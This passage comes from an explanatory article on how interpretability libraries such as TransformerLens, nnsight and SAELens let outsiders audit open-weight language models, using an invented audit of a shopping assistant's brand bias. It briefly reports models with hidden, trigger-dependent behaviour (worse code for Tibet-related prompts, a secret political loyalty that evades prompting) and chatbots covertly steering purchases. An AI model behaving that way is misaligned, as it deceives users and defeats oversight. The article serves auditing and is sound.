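# Open-source interpretability libraries and how far they lower the skill barrier to auditing AI models

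## What would an outsider have to do to audit a model from the inside?

Interpretability libraries are free software packages that let people read and change the numbers a neural network computes as it runs. The networks discussed here are language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, which write text one small piece at a time. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the finished model uses to pick its words. The research field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules from the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that many studies assume that understanding a model helps make it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

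An audit examines a model to find out whether it does something it should not. In January 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* reported that, as far as was publicly known, outside auditors given access by developers could do little more than query the systems and read some documentation. Open-weight models offer more access, because anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) and run the model. TransformerLens, nnsight, SAELens, Neuronpedia and circuit-tracer then provide many of the tools that researchers use, but having them does not guarantee that a person can carry out an audit.

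### A suspicion about a shopping assistant

In this invented example, a woman runs a shopping assistant on her own computer. A company made the assistant by training an open-weight model further to compare offers from online shops, then published it. After a few weeks, she notices that it recommends a retailer called Marlow more often than she thinks the retailer deserves. She can follow a programming tutorial but has never worked in an AI laboratory.

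Her suspicion is plausible. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, review count and ingredient description. One product had a real brand name and nine had invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. But when an invented brand had a small advantage in rating, price, reviews or ingredients, its share of wins rose from at most 6 per cent to between 64 and 80 per cent. Across all conditions, the brand name explained 1.2 per cent of the variation in ranking, while the product's position in the list explained 6.5 per cent. Real offers nearly always differ in something, so a person who checked such a model on everyday purchases would mostly see it follow price and rating, and could easily miss its preference for the real brand.

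Such recommendations can also change what people buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, in which many more people chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot actively tried to persuade them than when the books had sponsored places in ordinary search results.

### What the weights add to a chat window

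The obvious first step is to ask the model many questions and count its answers. This is black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box testing uses its internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* explains that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testing can show that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none.

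The limit matters most when a behaviour depends on context. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) describes a real instance in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. According to The Hacker News (2025), the model produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of ordinary cases, and code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2 per cent of cases when the prompt placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet. A tester who did not mention Tibet would have seen only the lower figure. Prompting can fail altogether when the trigger is narrower. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes open-weight models trained to favour one politician in special circumstances. Five prompting techniques all missed this behaviour until the auditor knew whom the model favoured.

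With the whole system on her own machine, the home user can run useful checks before she looks at any of the model's internal numbers. A shopping assistant usually consists of a model, standing instructions that the chat window does not display, and a way to search for products. Their effects are hard to tell apart from outside. At home she can read the instructions, and if they contain a line about Marlow, the audit is over. She can also give the model offers that she wrote herself, which rules out the search function as the cause.

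If the preference remains, it is in the model. With the weights, she can record what the model computes, change those computations partway through and train the model further. But the weights don't show where the preference came from. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. Evidence of a deal between the company and Marlow would be in contracts and datasets that she does not have.

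The best argument against examining a model's internals too soon is in the same paper, which holds that no form of access is uniformly better than the others and that query results, unlike internal evidence, are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Chu and Hou found the brand preference with prompts alone, because they thought to make the products identical. It therefore makes sense for the home user to establish with prompts that the preference exists, if she can, and then examine the model's internals for answers to the questions prompts leave open: what produces the preference, and whether it might appear in situations she has not tried.

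### What there is to look at

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Marlow" might be one token or two. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the list at every token position and passes it on. The running total is the residual stream, and Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory in which different parts of the model store and retrieve information. In a standard model, leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

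new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Attention heads move information between positions. When the model is about to name a shop, a head can bring in information about delivery times from three lines earlier in the prompt. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and adds new content, such as a fact the model associates with a name. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, which are scores for every token that could come next. The higher the logit for "Marlow", the more likely the assistant is to write it.

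Because every layer adds to the total, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed to that logit. Barez and colleagues cite this additive structure as a main reason this kind of model is suited to analysis.

An activation is the set of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token while it processes a text. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, a 500-token conversation produces about 65 million numbers in the residual stream alone. Software accesses activations through hooks, which are points in the model where a program can read an activation or replace it before the computation continues.

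The numbers mean little one at a time. Many neurons, the individual units of an MLP, respond to several unrelated things, although researchers first hoped each would stand for one. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. If so, a concept corresponds to a direction, a pattern across thousands of numbers that can be present more or less strongly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Below, "feature" means one of these learned directions, which ideally stands for one concept. However, Barez and colleagues list concepts that no single direction captures, and they treat the idea of concepts as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

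Directions also give the user a handle on behaviour. Steering means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

One way to find such a direction is to average the activations over texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. This may also work for brand preferences. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes groups of "brand-specific neurons" whose activations alter how readily a model recommends a given advertiser. The more strongly the researchers intervened on these neurons, the more prominent the brand became in the answers. However, they were looking for a way to sell this influence to advertisers, and they already knew which brands to look for.

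### Seven steps

There is no standard procedure for this kind of audit. The steps below are a provisional breakdown, meant to help assess how much of each step software can take over.

1. Load the model and reach its internals.
2. Choose prompts and a comparison model.
3. Compute readouts, meaning any numbers that summarise activations.
4. Put the readouts into words.
5. Form a hypothesis about behaviour.
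6. Test the hypothesis by intervention.
7. Decide what the result supports, including a result that finds nothing.

Researchers often describe their work in fewer steps. Sawant and Krejčí give a cycle of three stages: decompose the network into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the description. This cycle roughly covers steps 3 to 6 but omits the steps before and after those, where newcomers have to improvise because they lack a researcher's training.

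The home user first has to run the assistant inside a library that offers hooks, instead of in her usual chat program. She should then check that it still gives the same answers. If the library's copy behaves differently, the rest of her audit won't be about the assistant she has been talking to.

The second step largely determines what she can find. She writes a hundred prompts in which Marlow and a rival, Pell, offer the same product at the same price with the same rating and delivery time. Half of them list Marlow first, to cancel any effect of position. She can model the wording on her own past chats, an advantage that professional studies often lack. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most research on AI shopping advice has relied on queries that researchers designed and sent through programming interfaces. She then compares the assistant with the original model from which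 the company built it. If that model favours Marlow just as much, the company's training is not the source, and the likelier explanation is a default towards the familiar name, as Chu and Hou's results suggest.

Suppose the assistant picks Marlow in 80 of the 100 ties and the original model picks it in 52. She now has a real finding without having looked inside the model, which she does in step 3. At the last token before the assistant names a shop, she records the logits for "Marlow" and "Pell" and uses an SAE to split the activation into features. This gives her a table of feature numbers and strengths. A feature that responds to Marlow's name will probably rank high because the name is in the prompt, so its rank alone doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose.

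In step 4 she has to find out what the other entries stand for. Suppose feature 20,417 is active on texts about next-day delivery and free returns, and its automatic label, written by a language model that saw such texts, is "reliable shipping". The label may be right, too broad or too narrow, and she can only tell by comparing texts that activate the feature with similar texts that do not.

Feature 20,417 is more active in the assistant than in the original model when Marlow appears. In step 5 she turns this into a testable claim: when two offers are equal, the assistant treats Marlow as the more reliable shipper, which raises the logit of Marlow's name. Barez and colleagues warn, however, that further training can rotate the direction that represents a concept, causing a method to report an old concept as a new feature. They advise treating such differences as hypotheses that need further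 validation.

Step 6 supplies some of that. She picks a measure, here the logit of "Marlow" minus the logit of "Pell", and computes

effect = measure in the normal run − measure in the altered run

In the altered run she might remove feature 20,417, or use activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another, such as a run whose prompt names an unknown shop instead of Marlow. Suppose that removing the feature brings Marlow down from 80 wins to 60. She should then try removing randomly chosen directions of matching size, since damaging a model anywhere can change its answers. She should also check that the assistant can still compare prices, because an intervention that disrupts everything is weak evidence about how the model treats retailers. Barez and colleagues recommend both controls. They also stress that a successful intervention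 is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but that the change may have come through several features at once or by a route the model does not normally take.

She can conclude that, on these hundred prompts and in this version of the assistant, a feature that seems to concern reliable shipping accounts for part, but not all, of the preference for Marlow. She cannot tell whether anyone intended that preference.

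Step 7 is harder when nothing turns up. Suppose she removes each of the fifty most active features in turn and the assistant still picks Marlow 80 times. Her prompts have already established the preference, so only the explanation is missing. If her prompts had shown no preference either, and she had gone inside to make sure, she would need to word the result carefully. Barez and colleagues ask auditors to state what fraction of the features or computations they examined and to word the claim accordingly. She could report that none of the fifty most active features changed the choice on these prompts, but not that the assistant is neutral, because the cause of a preference may sit in a part of the model she did not examine or act only in a context she did not try. Researchers who test their tools on models with a planted behaviour can look up the right answer afterwards, but she cannot.

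### Four things that "skill" can mean

People who say that auditing a model takes skill may mean any of four barriers, and a tool can lower one without lowering the others.

Programming is the most visible skill required. Someone has to write the code that places hooks, runs a hundred prompts, stores the activations and repeats the run with a feature removed. Steps 1, 3 and 6 require the most programming.

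An outsider needs computing power, which is more a matter of money than knowledge. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes of memory just to load, and storing activations or comparing two models takes more. Training the tools for reading a model takes much more computing power than running it. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders, which are relatives of the SAE that imitate a model's MLP layers, can take thousands of hours on specialised processors for a model with nine billion parameters.

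The third barrier is therefore whether somebody has already made and published the components. If an SAE exists for her model, the home user can download it and start on step 3 the same evening. If none exists, her programming skill and patience won't help much. Her case, and probably many real ones, falls in between, because there may be an SAE for the popular original model but none for the company's retrained version. She can apply the original model's SAE to the retrained version, but features learned from one kind of activation can respond unreliably to another, and she would have to check how much that affects the accuracy of her table.

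The last barrier is judgement. An auditor has to think of testing ties, suspect that a feature for Marlow's name proves nothing, choose controls, and recognise when a result is solid enough to repeat to other people. Textbooks cover some of this, but much of it is tacit expertise, which people learn by doing research and which no manual or interface contains in full. Interpretability researchers don't have all the relevant judgement either. The home user may know that Marlow does deliver faster, which would change what feature 20,417 is evidence of. The software doesn't detect poor judgement. If a competent programmer with a rented processor and a published SAE picks a hundred prompts in which Marlow happens to be cheaper, the software will still return a table of results without an error message.

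## How do TransformerLens and nnsight give access to a model's internals?

The home user already has the assistant's weights. To read an activation, she also needs a program that runs the model and gives her access to its intermediate values. Most open-weight models run in PyTorch, a free framework for neural networks, using the transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that also hosts the models for download. PyTorch's built-in hooks provide this access, and a competent programmer can audit a model with them alone. TransformerLens and nnsight mostly remove work that such a programmer would otherwise repeat for every model and experiment.

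### Hooks written by hand

A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. It contains layers, each layer contains an attention module and an MLP, and these contain smaller parts. To change an activation, the user finds the right module, writes a function that receives the module's input or output, attaches it to the module, runs the model and then detaches the function. If the user forgets to detach it, it will keep changing the activation in every later run.

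*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's open-weight model with eight billion parameters. Setting three neurons in one MLP to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the" makes the model invert the meaning and produce, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". This intervention takes six lines with plain PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight. The difference hardly matters for a single experiment, but an audit may use dozens of access points, and plain PyTorch needs a new hook for each one.

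Module names cause more trouble because they differ between models. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). A script written for one model stops with an error message on the other, so the user at least knows where to look. Updates to the transformers library can do more damage. From version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly instead of in a tuple, a short list of results with the activations first. Older scripts that take the first item now get only the activations for the first prompt in the batch, and may carry on with the wrong numbers. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

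### TransformerLens, from copying models to wrapping them

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. In the project description, he recalls being frustrated with the open-source tools when he tried to do independent research. He modelled the interface on Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers used internally, and wanted people outside industry to be able to enter the field.

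He solved the naming problem by rewriting the models. TransformerLens contained one general language model, `HookedTransformer`, with built-in hooks at named points. When a user loaded GPT-2 or Llama, the library converted the published weights to fit `HookedTransformer` and ran its own code instead of Hugging Face's. Users could therefore write an analysis once and run it on every supported model.

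The drawback was that somebody had to reproduce each new architecture's computation inside the library and check the result. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the biggest pain point of the first two versions. Larson, who took over as main maintainer in February 2026, writes that version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families while requests for others piled up. Any difference between the copy and the original could also cause errors.

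TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the original Hugging Face model. Its new loader, `TransformerBridge`, reads the model's configuration file and picks an architecture adapter, which maps that architecture's module names to a common set of parts: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and blocks (the library's word for layers). It then places hooks on those parts under uniform names. Layers are counted from zero, so the activation that leaves the fifteenth layer is at `blocks.14.hook_out` whether the model is GPT-2 or Llama. To add an architecture, a contributor now writes an adapter, and a test suite compares the wrapped model's output with the original's.

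The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, and the project now reports more than 50 architectures. It covers so many models because one adapter serves every model with the same architecture. The project separately records which models its contributors have verified from end to end. The home user's assistant is a retrained version of a popular model, so the existing adapter should fit it even though nobody has tested that particular model. She can pass the loader a model she has already opened with Hugging Face's software.

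In April, Larson said that the new loader did not yet properly handle spreading a model over several graphics processors (GPUs) or loading quantised models, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Chat programs for home computers often use quantised copies. If hers does, the full-precision model in TransformerLens may answer a few of her hundred ties differently from the copy in her chat program.

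### Why the same model can give two sets of numbers

The old TransformerLens also altered a model's weights as it loaded them, which was meant to simplify analysis without changing the predictions. The new loader leaves the weights unchanged unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in the library's behavior, and it can easily confuse someone following an older tutorial.

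One of the alterations is folding. Before the stream enters an attention module or an MLP, a typical model rescales it and multiplies each number by a learned weight. The next operation multiplies by further weights, so the library can merge the two multiplications. Suppose a rescaled number is 2, its learned weight is 3 and the next weight is 0.5:

raw model: 2 × 3 = 6, then 6 × 0.5 = 3

folded model: 2 × (3 × 0.5) = 2 × 1.5 = 3

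The result is 3 both times, but a hook between the two multiplications reads 6 in the raw model and 2 in the folded one.

Centring, another alteration, subtracts the average logit from each logit. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, "Marlow", "Pell" and "the", with logits of 5, 2 and −1, the average would be 2 and the centred logits would be 3, 0 and −3. The probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits, and the logit of "Marlow" would still be 3 higher than that of "Pell". But a user who reported only the logit of "Marlow" would report 5 without centring and 3 with it.

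Weight processing changes a model's predictions slightly because computers round numbers. Rounding matters most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, because a tiny error can change which MLPs are chosen. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on one such model, Mixtral, in which the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The maintainers recommend skipping weight processing for these models.

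The altered weights are still useful because they make it easier to work out how much each part of the model contributed to a logit, and they let researchers reproduce older results. The home user can work in either mode if she reports differences between logits, notes which mode she used and never copies an activation from one mode into the other. She also needs to use any downloaded direction or SAE in the mode it was trained in, because activations differ between the modes.

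### nnsight and the tracing context

nnsight has worked with the original model from the start. David Bau's group at Northeastern University and its collaborators built it for any PyTorch network, including image generators, whereas TransformerLens handles language models. The user opens a tracing context, an indented block of code in which she refers to internal values as if she already had them:

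```python
with model.trace(prompt):
    hidden = model.model.layers[14].output.save()
```

The block describes what should happen once the model reaches the fifteenth layer, and nothing has run yet when she writes the second line. `.save()` marks a value she wants to keep, and nnsight discards the rest. If she assigned a new value to `.output` inside the block, the model would continue with that value.

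Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how nnsight turns the block into an intervention graph, which records the user's operations and where they connect to the model. "Getters" carry values out of the model into the user's calculation, and "setters" carry results back in. The combined graph of the model and these operations must not contain a loop. The user cannot read the output of layer 20 and use it to change layer 5 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. She would need one run to collect the value and another to insert it, as in activation patching.

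Newer versions of NNsight achieve the same result by running the user's code alongside the model. The code pauses when it needs a value that the model has not yet computed, and resumes when a PyTorch hook delivers it. The user therefore has to write her steps in the order the model performs them.

Because nnsight leaves each model unchanged, module names still differ between architectures. *nnterp*, a small library on top of nnsight, renames the modules so that `model.layers_output[5]` works for GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and others. It also returns the activations directly, even when the original layer wraps them in a tuple. Dumas tested it on more than 50 model variants.

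nnterp's checks, which run whenever it loads a model, are more useful to a newcomer, who might not know about tests that an experienced researcher would run out of habit. They verify that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1, that an intervention changes the output and that skipping a layer has the expected effects. According to Dumas, these checks caught the change in transformers 4.54 on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks that don't guarantee correctness, and access to attention weights remains fragile because it depends on variable names deep inside Hugging Face's code.

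nnterp and TransformerLens 3 have ended up with nearly the same design, an original Hugging Face model under a layer of common names. For a first audit, the choice between them is largely one of taste. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared nnsight with TransformerLens and two other libraries, using Llama-3.1-8B on a machine with four H100s, which are GPUs made for data centres. All four patched a batch of 32 prompts in about a third of a second. TransformerLens took 21 seconds to load the model and nnsight took 6, but that was the old TransformerLens, which had to convert the weights first.

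### Running the model on somebody else's computer

Neither library reduces the memory a model needs. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer may have, but Llama-3.1-405B needs 810 gigabytes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that this barrier was shaping interpretability research and examined 184 papers in the field. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Much better open-weight models were available by then.

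nnsight's developers also built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that keeps large models loaded and shares them among many users. When a user adds `remote=True` to the tracing context, nnsight sends the instructions to NDIF, which runs them inside the model and returns only the values the user saved. An experiment that needs one logit difference therefore sends back one number instead of millions of activations. In the developers' tests on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, the connection added a roughly constant delay, and remote patching was faster than running the model on their own machine for models of about three billion parameters or more.

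NDIF's hardware is good but limited. *The Fabric* says the service runs on H200 and A40 processors in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200s and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 processors for the whole country. The same copy lists Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters as "hot", and the 405-billion version and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which presumably means the service has to load them before use. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also mentions gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and says NDIF can deploy other models on demand.

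NDIF's pages give conflicting rules about who may use its service. *Get Started* offers a free key and describes every hosted model as open for public use. *The Fabric* restricts the publicly funded computers to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator there. The home user has no university and may not live in the United States, so under the stricter rule she would need a US collaborator. She would also have to find out whether NDIF will deploy a little-known shopping assistant. If it does, the prompts she based on her past chats will leave her computer.

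She may not need NDIF, because a model small enough to run as a home shopping assistant can be studied on the same computer or on a rented processor. Nanda argues that small models in a free online notebook are enough for many open research problems. NDIF is more useful for comparing the assistant with a much larger model, or for auditing a model too large for any machine the auditor can afford. NDIF also has a browser application, Workbench, for running experiments without code.

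### interp-engine and the price of speed

Companies that serve models to the public use inference servers, programs that process many requests at once and use each GPU as fully as possible. The optimizations that make these servers fast also make activations hard to collect. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, explains in *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* that its engineers had to modify such a server because they could not simply attach hooks to it and store the activations.

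Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, released its own library, interp-engine, on 31 August 2026. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes how the library runs on the inference server vLLM by default and can read and write activations at 34 standard hook points. The hook points have the same names across models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, and a diagram of each architecture shows where each point is and the code to read it.

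Lin reports that interp-engine completed one analysis of DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's software with the same output, and that its throughput on large models like this one can be more than 40 times as high. These are the developer's own measurements. *vLLM-Lens*, the paper introducing a similar tool, reports that the tool extracted activations from a 30-billion-parameter model 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's version for vLLM and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. Such comparisons age quickly. The paper adds that a newer nnsight version, then in development, would be roughly as fast as that tool.

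Speed barely matters for the home user. Her hundred prompts come to perhaps 20,000 tokens, which take just over three minutes to process even at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire wanted activations for three billion tokens, which would take about a year at that rate.

Two other parts of interp-engine would help an outsider more. Lin's team compared its output with that of Hugging Face's software and other interpretability libraries on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix wrong outputs in some of those libraries. Anyone can rerun the comparison. The library also has a GPU sizer, in which the user enters a model and the hook points she needs. The tool then suggests the smallest suitable GPU, shows how the model will fill its memory and supplies the code to load it. Without it, an outsider could easily rent the wrong machine and find out only when the program crashes, after she has paid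 for it.

### One activation patch, line by line

The home user now wants to know where in the assistant Marlow's name affects the choice. She needs two prompts that are identical, including the price and rating, except for the shop's name. The clean prompt has the assistant choose between Marlow and Pell. The corrupted prompt replaces Marlow with Varden, a shop she made up.

Her earlier measure, the logit of "Marlow" minus the logit of "Pell", no longer works. The corrupted prompt does not contain the word "Marlow", so its logit would drop even in a neutral assistant. She instead labels the shops A and B and compares the logits of the two letters.

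```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("example/shopping-assistant")

clean = ("Shop A: Marlow, 20 dollars, 4.5 stars. "
         "Shop B: Pell, 20 dollars, 4.5 stars. The better choice is shop")
corrupted = clean.replace("Marlow", "Varden")

A = model.to_tokens(" A", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]
B = model.to_tokens(" B", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]

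def score(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, A] - logits[0, -1, B]).item()

point = "blocks.14.hook_out"
clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted)

def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1, :] = cache[point][:, -1, :]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(point, patch)])

print(score(clean_logits), score(corrupted_logits), score(patched_logits))
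# 3.0  -1.0  1.0
```

The code runs the model three times. In the clean run, `run_with_cache` stores the activations, and A leads B by 3.0. In the corrupted run, A trails by 1.0, so the assistant slightly prefers Pell to a shop it has never come across. (It may also slightly prefer whatever comes second. The position is the same in both prompts, so this should largely cancel out when she compares them.)

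In the patched run, the model processes the prompt about Varden and computes its first fifteen layers as it did in the corrupted run. At `blocks.14.hook_out`, the library passes the activations to her `patch` function. The activations here are an array with three dimensions, for the prompt, the token position and the entries in the stream, as TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* sets out for each hook point. The function replaces only the numbers at the last position, marked −1, with those from the clean run. The remaining layers then work with the state from the prompt about Varden at every position except the last, which holds the state from the prompt about Marlow.

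The score of the patched run is 1.0. To see how much of the name's effect has come back, she divides the change that the patch produced by the whole gap between the clean and the corrupted run:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

= (1.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0))

= 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5

The patch moves the choice halfway back towards Marlow, so the last position already holds some information derived from the name after fifteen layers. The rest probably arrives in later layers. In the patched run, attention heads in those layers can still attend to the shop's name, but the information they get there comes from Varden.

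In nnsight, the same experiment takes two tracing contexts. In the first, she runs the model on the clean prompt and saves `model.model.layers[14].output[:, -1]`. In the second, she runs it on the corrupted prompt and assigns the saved value to the same place. The logic and the numbers stay the same, and the library and the user each do the same parts of the work.

| Part of the experiment | What the library supplies | What the user chose |
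|---|---|---|
| Loading | An adapter for the architecture, with hooks in place | The model, its version and the weight-processing mode |
| Prompts | Conversion of text into tokens | The wording, and changing nothing but the name |
| Score | A logit for every token in the vocabulary | The letters A and B, at the last position |
| Place | A name that works in every supported model | The fifteenth layer, last token |
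| Patch | Pausing the run, passing on the activation, continuing with the new one | A value from the Marlow run, where zeros or an average were also possible |
| Result | Three sets of logits | The formula, and what she takes 0.5 to mean |

The library calls store activations by name, attach the function at the right moment and remove it afterwards. Doing this without the library would require real programming skill, but she can copy the calls from a tutorial almost unchanged. The lines that define the prompts, the score and the place are simple Python, but they determine the result. She also has to know things that the code doesn't show. Marlow and Varden must split into the same number of tokens, or the positions in the two prompts will not line up. A user's message to a chat model is normally wrapped in special markers. This code leaves them out, so the assistant may behave differently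 from the one in her chat window.

Even a correct program would have given her a number useless for learning about Marlow if she had patched at the wrong layer. If she had patched the last position after the final layer, the restored share would have been exactly 1 for any prompt and any model, because the model computes its next word from that activation alone. At the same position after the first layer, the share would probably have been close to 0, because the name has had little chance to influence the last token by then.

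Researchers therefore often repeat the patch at every layer and position, which takes 1,280 runs for a model with 32 layers and a prompt of 40 tokens. At the speed that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured on their H100s, these would take about seven minutes, and each run could include 32 prompt pairs. A loop of a few lines produces a grid of the results, which would show roughly where information about the name sits at each layer and when it reaches the last token, but not what that information is. The assistant could represent Marlow as a reliable shipper or merely as a familiar name, and patching either activation could restore half of the effect. In both cases, she would see only a list of about 4,000 numbers.

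## What do SAELens and Neuronpedia provide ready-made?

The activation patch left the home user with a list of about 4,000 numbers that carries half of the effect of Marlow's name. To find out what the numbers represent, she needs an SAE that splits them into features and a description of each feature. Producing these takes a lot of work, but other people have already done it for many popular open-weight models. SAELens is a free library for training SAEs and running published ones, and Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up their features. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia and maintains SAELens.

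### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE consists of an encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is present in an activation, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths. The standard form, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give it, comes down to two equations:

f = σ(E(a − b) + c)

â = Df + b

Here a is the activation, f is the list of feature strengths, and â is the rebuilt activation. E and D are tables of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The function σ sets weak matches to zero. In the JumpReLU design, for example, a match is weak if it falls below its feature's own threshold.

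Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS

The first term is the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. S measures how many features are in use, and λ sets the weight of S. In the basic version that *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes, S is the number of active features.

A toy case shows how the two terms compete. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, a = (3, 4.5), and the SAE has three features with the directions "delivery" (1, 0), "returns" (0, 1) and "reliable shop" (0.6, 0.8). With all offsets at zero, the encoder multiplies the activation by each direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

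delivery: 1 × 3 + 0 × 4.5 = 3

returns: 0 × 3 + 1 × 4.5 = 4.5

reliable shop: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4

If the threshold is 5, only "reliable shop" remains, so f = (0, 0, 5.4). The decoder then computes â = 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), and the squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. An encoder with other weights and thresholds could have returned f = (3, 4.5, 0) instead, which rebuilds the activation exactly but uses two features. Which description has the lower loss depends on λ:

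| Description | Squared error | Active features | Loss at λ = 0.2 | Loss at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reliable shop" | 0.09 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| "delivery" and "returns" | 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.2, training favours an SAE that represents this activation as one concept, "reliable shop", while at λ = 0.05 it favours one that represents it as two, "delivery" and "returns". The activation is the same two numbers in both cases, so the concepts an auditor sees depend partly on a setting that somebody else chose.

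Real SAEs have far more features than there are numbers in the activation. One for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, turns 2,304 numbers per token into about 16,000 features. Only a few should be active at once. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs to use between 10 and 150 features per token.

### What SAELens does, and what its user must decide

SAELens downloads a published SAE when the user gives the name of the release and the SAE's place in the model. The home user can take the activation from TransformerLens, nnsight or Hugging Face's software, and the rest is short:

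```python
sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release, sae_id)
features = sae.encode(activation)
rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
```

The variable `features` holds the list f from the equations, and `rebuilt` holds â. The library accepts any activation of the right length (its start page demonstrates the calls on random numbers), so she has to check that the SAE was trained on activations from the layer she is using.

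Training a new SAE takes a longer script. The user specifies a model, a hook point and a collection of texts, and SAELens runs the model on the texts, collects the activations and trains the SAE on them. According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a decent SAE for a real language model typically takes hours to train on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. The user still has to choose the layer, the texts, the number of features, the learning rate and how to keep the list of active features sparse. Some designs penalise active features, as in the toy case. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number per token across a batch.

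The guide warns that the default settings may not be the best and advises copying the settings file of a published SAE. A newcomer still needs to know which settings matter. The guide's sample script trains an SAE for a one-layer toy model on about 123 million tokens (30,000 batches of 4,096). For a JumpReLU SAE, the guide recommends at least two billion tokens and ideally four billion, or 16 to 33 times as many. A newcomer who swapped in a real model but left the token count unchanged would still get a working SAE, though probably a poor one. SAELens also records charts during training, including the reconstruction error and the number of dead features, which never activate and so waste space, but the user has to read the charts and decide when something has gone wrong.

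### Testing SAEs against known features

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so someone training an SAE cannot check its features against that list. SynthSAEBench, made by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and now part of SAELens, provides artificial activations for which the list is known. It generates each activation, a set of 768 numbers, by adding up directions from a list of 16,384. Some directions tend to occur together, and others occur only alongside a more general one, as a direction for golden retrievers would occur only alongside one for dogs.

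They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations and measured how closely the learned directions matched the known ones, how many SAE features duplicated each other, and how well each feature detected its concept. Two quantities go into the measure of detection. Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which the concept was really present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the feature was active:

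F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

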